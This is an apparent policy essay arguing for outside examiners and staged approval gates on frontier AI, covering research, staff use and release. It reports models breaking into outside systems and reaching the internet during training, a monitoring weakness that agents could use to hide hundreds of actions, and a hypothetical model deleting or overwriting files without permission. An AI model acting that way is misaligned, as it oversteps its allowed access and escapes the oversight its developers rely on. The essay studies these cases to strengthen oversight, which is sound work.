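A developer shouldn't be able to avoid a test by labeling a change as "configuration". Giving a model the password to a customer's files may take one line on a settings page and leave the model unchanged, but it can matter more than a month of training.

Small changes can also accumulate unnoticed. Ten updates that each raise the rate of a harmful failure by 8% would together more than double it (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16), though none looks alarming alone. The examiner should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed the full test, rather than with the previous update. Developers with a good record could get lighter checks if the regulator can withdraw the privilege. Microsoft's exemption for Xbox updates already gives such developers lighter checks.

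### Why a gate at public release can come too late

In 2026, models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, entered real outside systems during tests, before or apart from any release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says its models were running with reduced safeguards in the Hugging Face case so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

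The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Even a strict gate at public release would not have applied to it.

Research can be riskier than public use. The models have not yet finished their safety training, and nobody watches each of the many actions they take during training. Researchers also sometimes use larger groups of agents than any customer would. For example, OpenAI says it put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

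### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review of its behavior and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The details in the table come from 日本時事新聞's account, except for the last column, which lists what an outside body would have to add.

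| Stage | What the model can reach | OpenAI's main checks | What an outside body would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | An isolated system with no internet access | Attempts by strong models to break out; monitoring of all frontier model output | Notice before major training runs, and its own tests of the isolation |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model; filters against misuse | A fixed criterion and the power to refuse |
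| Public release | Customers' data and tools | More safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models | A binding decision, published with any waiver |

The decision to let staff use a model before release deserves more attention than it usually gets. Employees are a small and fairly trustworthy group, but the model gains access to the company's own code and infrastructure, so a faulty model could damage the systems its developer uses to control it.

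OpenAI has also tried to apply its gate during training. In August, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. That level requires safeguards during development even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

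### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off after about 12 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down manually.

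OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, it added two independent barriers to internet access and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved.

OpenAI has since announced a central system for halting research jobs. *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if Control Room fails. The halt happens at the level of the shared computing system, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop command into a program.

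This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds starts only when staff decide to stop the model. If they take two hours to decide, the model runs for two hours and 35 seconds. OpenAI also has monitoring that should stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, but an automatic stop failed in September. An outside body should run surprise drills and measure the time from the first alert to the last output.

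It should check repairs too. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

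OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, with procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors can find and report problems, but a regulator would still need authority to stop the work. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An outside body should be able to publish over the company's objection, except for details that would help attackers.

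American lawmakers disagree about who should decide whether to halt a dangerous AI system. Stan reports that one bill in Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order that such a system be slowed or stopped, while another would leave the decision to the company. Neither bill is law. Experts also doubt that an off switch would be enough, since a large model may run in data centers that its developer doesn't fully control. This is a reason to test the switch before a model is deployed that widely.

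An outside body can't approve every experiment without slowing research, including safety research. It could require approval only for the largest training runs, tests of dangerous abilities with reduced safeguards, and releasing a model to staff, and use monitoring and random checks for routine experiments.

### One model taken through a staged gate

Suppose a company is developing a model called Heron, and an outside examiner can refuse to approve each step. One criterion is that Heron deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

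The examiner allows two official attempts, each with 8,750 independent tasks and no more than three failures. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the allowed limit would pass a single attempt about 2.5% of the time, and at least one of two attempts about 5% of the time. A model with a tenth of that failure rate would pass a single attempt about 99% of the time, so a careful developer is unlikely to fail through bad luck.

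| Week | Event | Result | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Test of isolation and a surprise halt drill | No escape; job stops 4 minutes after the alert, against a limit of 5 | Main training may begin |
| 10 | Review before staff use | Passes | 500 employees may use Heron |
| 14 | First test for public release | 14 failures in 8,750 tasks | Refused |
| 15 | Request for a waiver | Company promises a fix within 30 days of launch | Refused and published |
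| 19 | Second test, with new tasks | 1 failure in 8,750 tasks | Released |
| 32 | Update gives Heron access to shared folders | 2 failures in 8,750 tasks | Released to 1% of customers |
| 33 | Monitoring of the first customers | 70 failures in 50,000 tasks | Update withdrawn |

Fourteen failures is a rate of 1 in 625. The company asks for a waiver because a competitor is about to release a similar model. It expects customers to give Heron a million tasks a day, so 30 days at that failure rate would mean about 48,000 unauthorized deletions. The official refuses because many customers would lose files they couldn't recover and nobody has tested the promised fix.

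The company trains Heron to ask before it deletes anything. The examiner repeats the file test with new tasks and checks that Heron hasn't started overwriting files instead, which would do the same damage but still meet the criterion. A short version of the other tests finds no new problem. The failure has delayed the launch by five weeks, at $50 million a week, so the company has good reason to test deletions earlier next time.

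In week 32, the company describes access to shared folders as a settings change. The examiner treats it as a new tool and repeats the file test. Heron passes, but the update goes to only 1% of customers at first. Those customers report 70 unauthorized deletions on the first day. A model exactly at the limit would average 50 and reach 70 less than 1% of the time. A full release would have caused about 7,000 unauthorized deletions that day.

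The test missed the fault because each of its folders had a single owner. In the customers' shared folders, Heron treated one owner's permission as permission from all the owners. The company withdraws the update and starts on a fix, and the examiner adds shared folders to the test for every developer's next model.
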